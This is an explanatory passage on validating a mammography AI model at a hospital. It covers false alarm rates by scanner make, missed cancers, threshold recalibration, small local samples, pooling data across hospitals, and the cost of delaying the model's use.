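The clearest finding is that the false positive rate in group 2 breaks the 2-point rule. Sensitivity also looks worse there, but the interval is too wide to be sure. The model overestimates risk in groups 1 and 2, as the hospital expected, and more so in group 2. Poor calibration doesn't rule out a model that only replaces a reader, but doctors should not quote its percentages to patients until it is recalibrated.

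The planned analysis by machine explains the gap.

| Healthy women flagged | Main site, make X | Mobile unit, make Z |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1,676 of 28,738 (5.8%) | 120 of 1,200 (10.0%) |
| Group 2 | 67 of 1,133 (5.9%) | 350 of 3,500 (10.0%) |

On the same machine, the two groups have the same false alarm rate. The gap exists because the mobile unit screens three-quarters of the healthy women in group 2 and only 4% of those in group 1. A hospital that had recorded ethnicity but not the machine might have set a separate threshold for group 2, which would not have helped the group 1 women screened in the mobile unit.

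Next, two radiologists re-read the mammograms of the 94 cancers that the model missed, mixed with normal mammograms so that they don't know which are which. They can see a tumour in 34 of the 94. These visible but missed tumours account for 23 of the 312 cancers at the main site (7%) and 11 of the 48 in the mobile unit (23%). The radiologists can't see the other 60 either, so those are little help in judging the model. The review supports the idea that the model handles images from make Z badly, since the radiologists can see tumours that it missed.

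Changing the threshold would not fix the model's performance at the mobile unit. The model found 29 of the unit's 48 cancers (60%), while the second reader found 33 (69%), and the model also raised more false alarms.

At the main site, the model found 237 of 312 cancers and the second reader found 228, a difference of 2.9 percentage points in the model's favour (interval −1.3 to +7.0). They disagreed on 45 cancers. The model passes both rules at this site.

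The old mammograms can't show how the model behaves on today's machines, so the hospital also runs it silently on new mammograms for three months. It flags 226 of 2,600 women at the main site (8.7%), compared with 6.6% in the old data. The interval for the new rate, 7.6% to 9.8%, excludes 6.6%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The hospital raises the threshold until the share of women flagged returns to 6.6%. This assumes the scores have simply shifted upward, which the hospital can't confirm until it knows which women had cancer.

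Under its own rules, the hospital can now replace the second reader at the main site but must keep both radiologists for the mobile unit. Waiting for more data from the mobile unit would not help much, because it finds about 16 cancers a year and estimating sensitivity to within 5 points takes about 246 cancers. The hospital would do better to ask the company to train on images from make Z, look for other hospitals that use the same machine, or replace the scanner.

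### When local cancers are too few

Group 3 had 11 cancers in three years. At that rate, the hospital would need 67 years to collect 246 cancers, or 17 years to collect the 62 needed for a margin of error of 10 points. It has several options besides waiting that long.

Eleven cancers can be enough to detect a very low sensitivity. If the model's true sensitivity in group 3 were only 40%, it would find 8 or more of the 11 cancers about 3% of the time. Finding 8 therefore makes a sensitivity that low unlikely, but 11 cancers are too few to distinguish 60% from 85%. The false positive rate is already known to within about 1.5 percentage points.

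The hospital can also search further back. Sensitivity depends only on women who had cancer, so staff can pull only the mammograms of women in group 3 who had cancer over ten years. That would give about 37 cancers, some imaged on machines the hospital no longer uses.

Pooling results across hospitals helps more, since twenty similar hospitals with the same three years of records would together have about 220 cancers in group 3. Each hospital can run the model on its own images and share only the counts, so no patient records have to leave the hospital. The hospitals should first agree on a follow-up period so that their counts are comparable.

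Statisticians can also use outside evidence. Suppose a test in another country found a sensitivity of 75% in a similar group, and the hospital decides to treat this as 20 extra cancers, 15 of them found. Added to its own 8 of 11, that makes 23 of 31, or 74%, with an interval of roughly 58% to 88%, compared with 43% to 90% from the local data alone. However, the choice of 20 is a judgement, and if women in group 3 differ from the women abroad, the calculation hides the difference that the hospital is looking for.

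A hospital a tenth of the size, with 36 cancers in three years, would be able to estimate the model's overall sensitivity only to within about 14 percentage points. It can compare the women it serves and the machines it uses with those in the training data, measure the false positive rate and review missed cancers, but it shouldn't decide on its own whether the model meets a 5-point margin. A regional programme should test that using data from all its small hospitals together.

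### The cost of waiting

Women go without the model while it is being checked, and this objection to checking carries most weight where radiologists are scarce. DenseBreast-info's *Mammography AI Screening Tools, Comparative Tables* puts the average gain from AI support at 1.0 to 1.4 extra cancers found per 1,000 mammograms. For a service that screens 12,000 women a year with one reader per mammogram, that is 12 to 17 extra cancers a year. A three-month check would delay three or four diagnoses. A two-year study would delay 24 to 34, which could easily do more harm than the study prevents.

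Lekadir and colleagues report that the expert panel that wrote their guidance dropped a proposal for third parties to carry out clinical evaluations because many thought it impractical at scale, especially where resources are limited.

The estimated harm from delaying a model's use assumes that the model works as well in the new place as where researchers measured its benefit, which the check is meant to test. DenseBreast-info, which has corporate supporters, reports that AI doesn't generally increase false alarms. At one London service, however, an outdated threshold led Google's system to flag three times as many women as the first readers did. In a service that screens 12,000 women a year, a gap that size would mean 900 more women flagged each year. If one radiologist also does the ultrasounds and biopsies, women with cancer will wait longer.

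Most of the delay is also avoidable, because the old mammograms and the outcomes of women who had cancer years ago already exist. A hospital with digital images and a pathology register could run a model on 100 past cancers and 1,000 healthy women in a few weeks. This would estimate sensitivity to within about 9 percentage points and the false positive rate to within about 1.5. That is too imprecise to detect a small gap between groups, but it would reveal a mammography machine whose images the model can't handle or a threshold that is badly wrong.

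The amount of checking should depend on what happens to women whom the model doesn't flag. If the model only decides which mammograms a radiologist reads first, a mammogram with a missed cancer waits in the ordinary queue, and the short check is enough to start. The short check is also enough to start with a model that gives a second opinion where one radiologist works alone, as long as the clinic can handle the extra recalls. A model that replaces a reader can miss cancers that the service finds today, so it needs the full procedure.

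Checks are hardest in regions where nobody reads mammograms. The alternative there is no screening, so requiring the model to match a second reader would be the wrong test. These regions are also the least likely to have digital archives or a cancer registry, so the short check may be impossible. Clinics could start using the model and send a sample of the unflagged mammograms to radiologists elsewhere, but this may reveal few of the cancers the model misses. At the invented hospital, about 3 in 1,000 unflagged women had cancer, so a sample of 500 would contain one or two, and the radiologists might not be able to see them.

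Those radiologists would be better employed building a test set in advance, from women in the region who have already had a lump biopsied. The set would contain too many large tumours and too few early ones, so a good score would not prove that the model finds small cancers, but a bad score on large tumours would be reason enough not to start.
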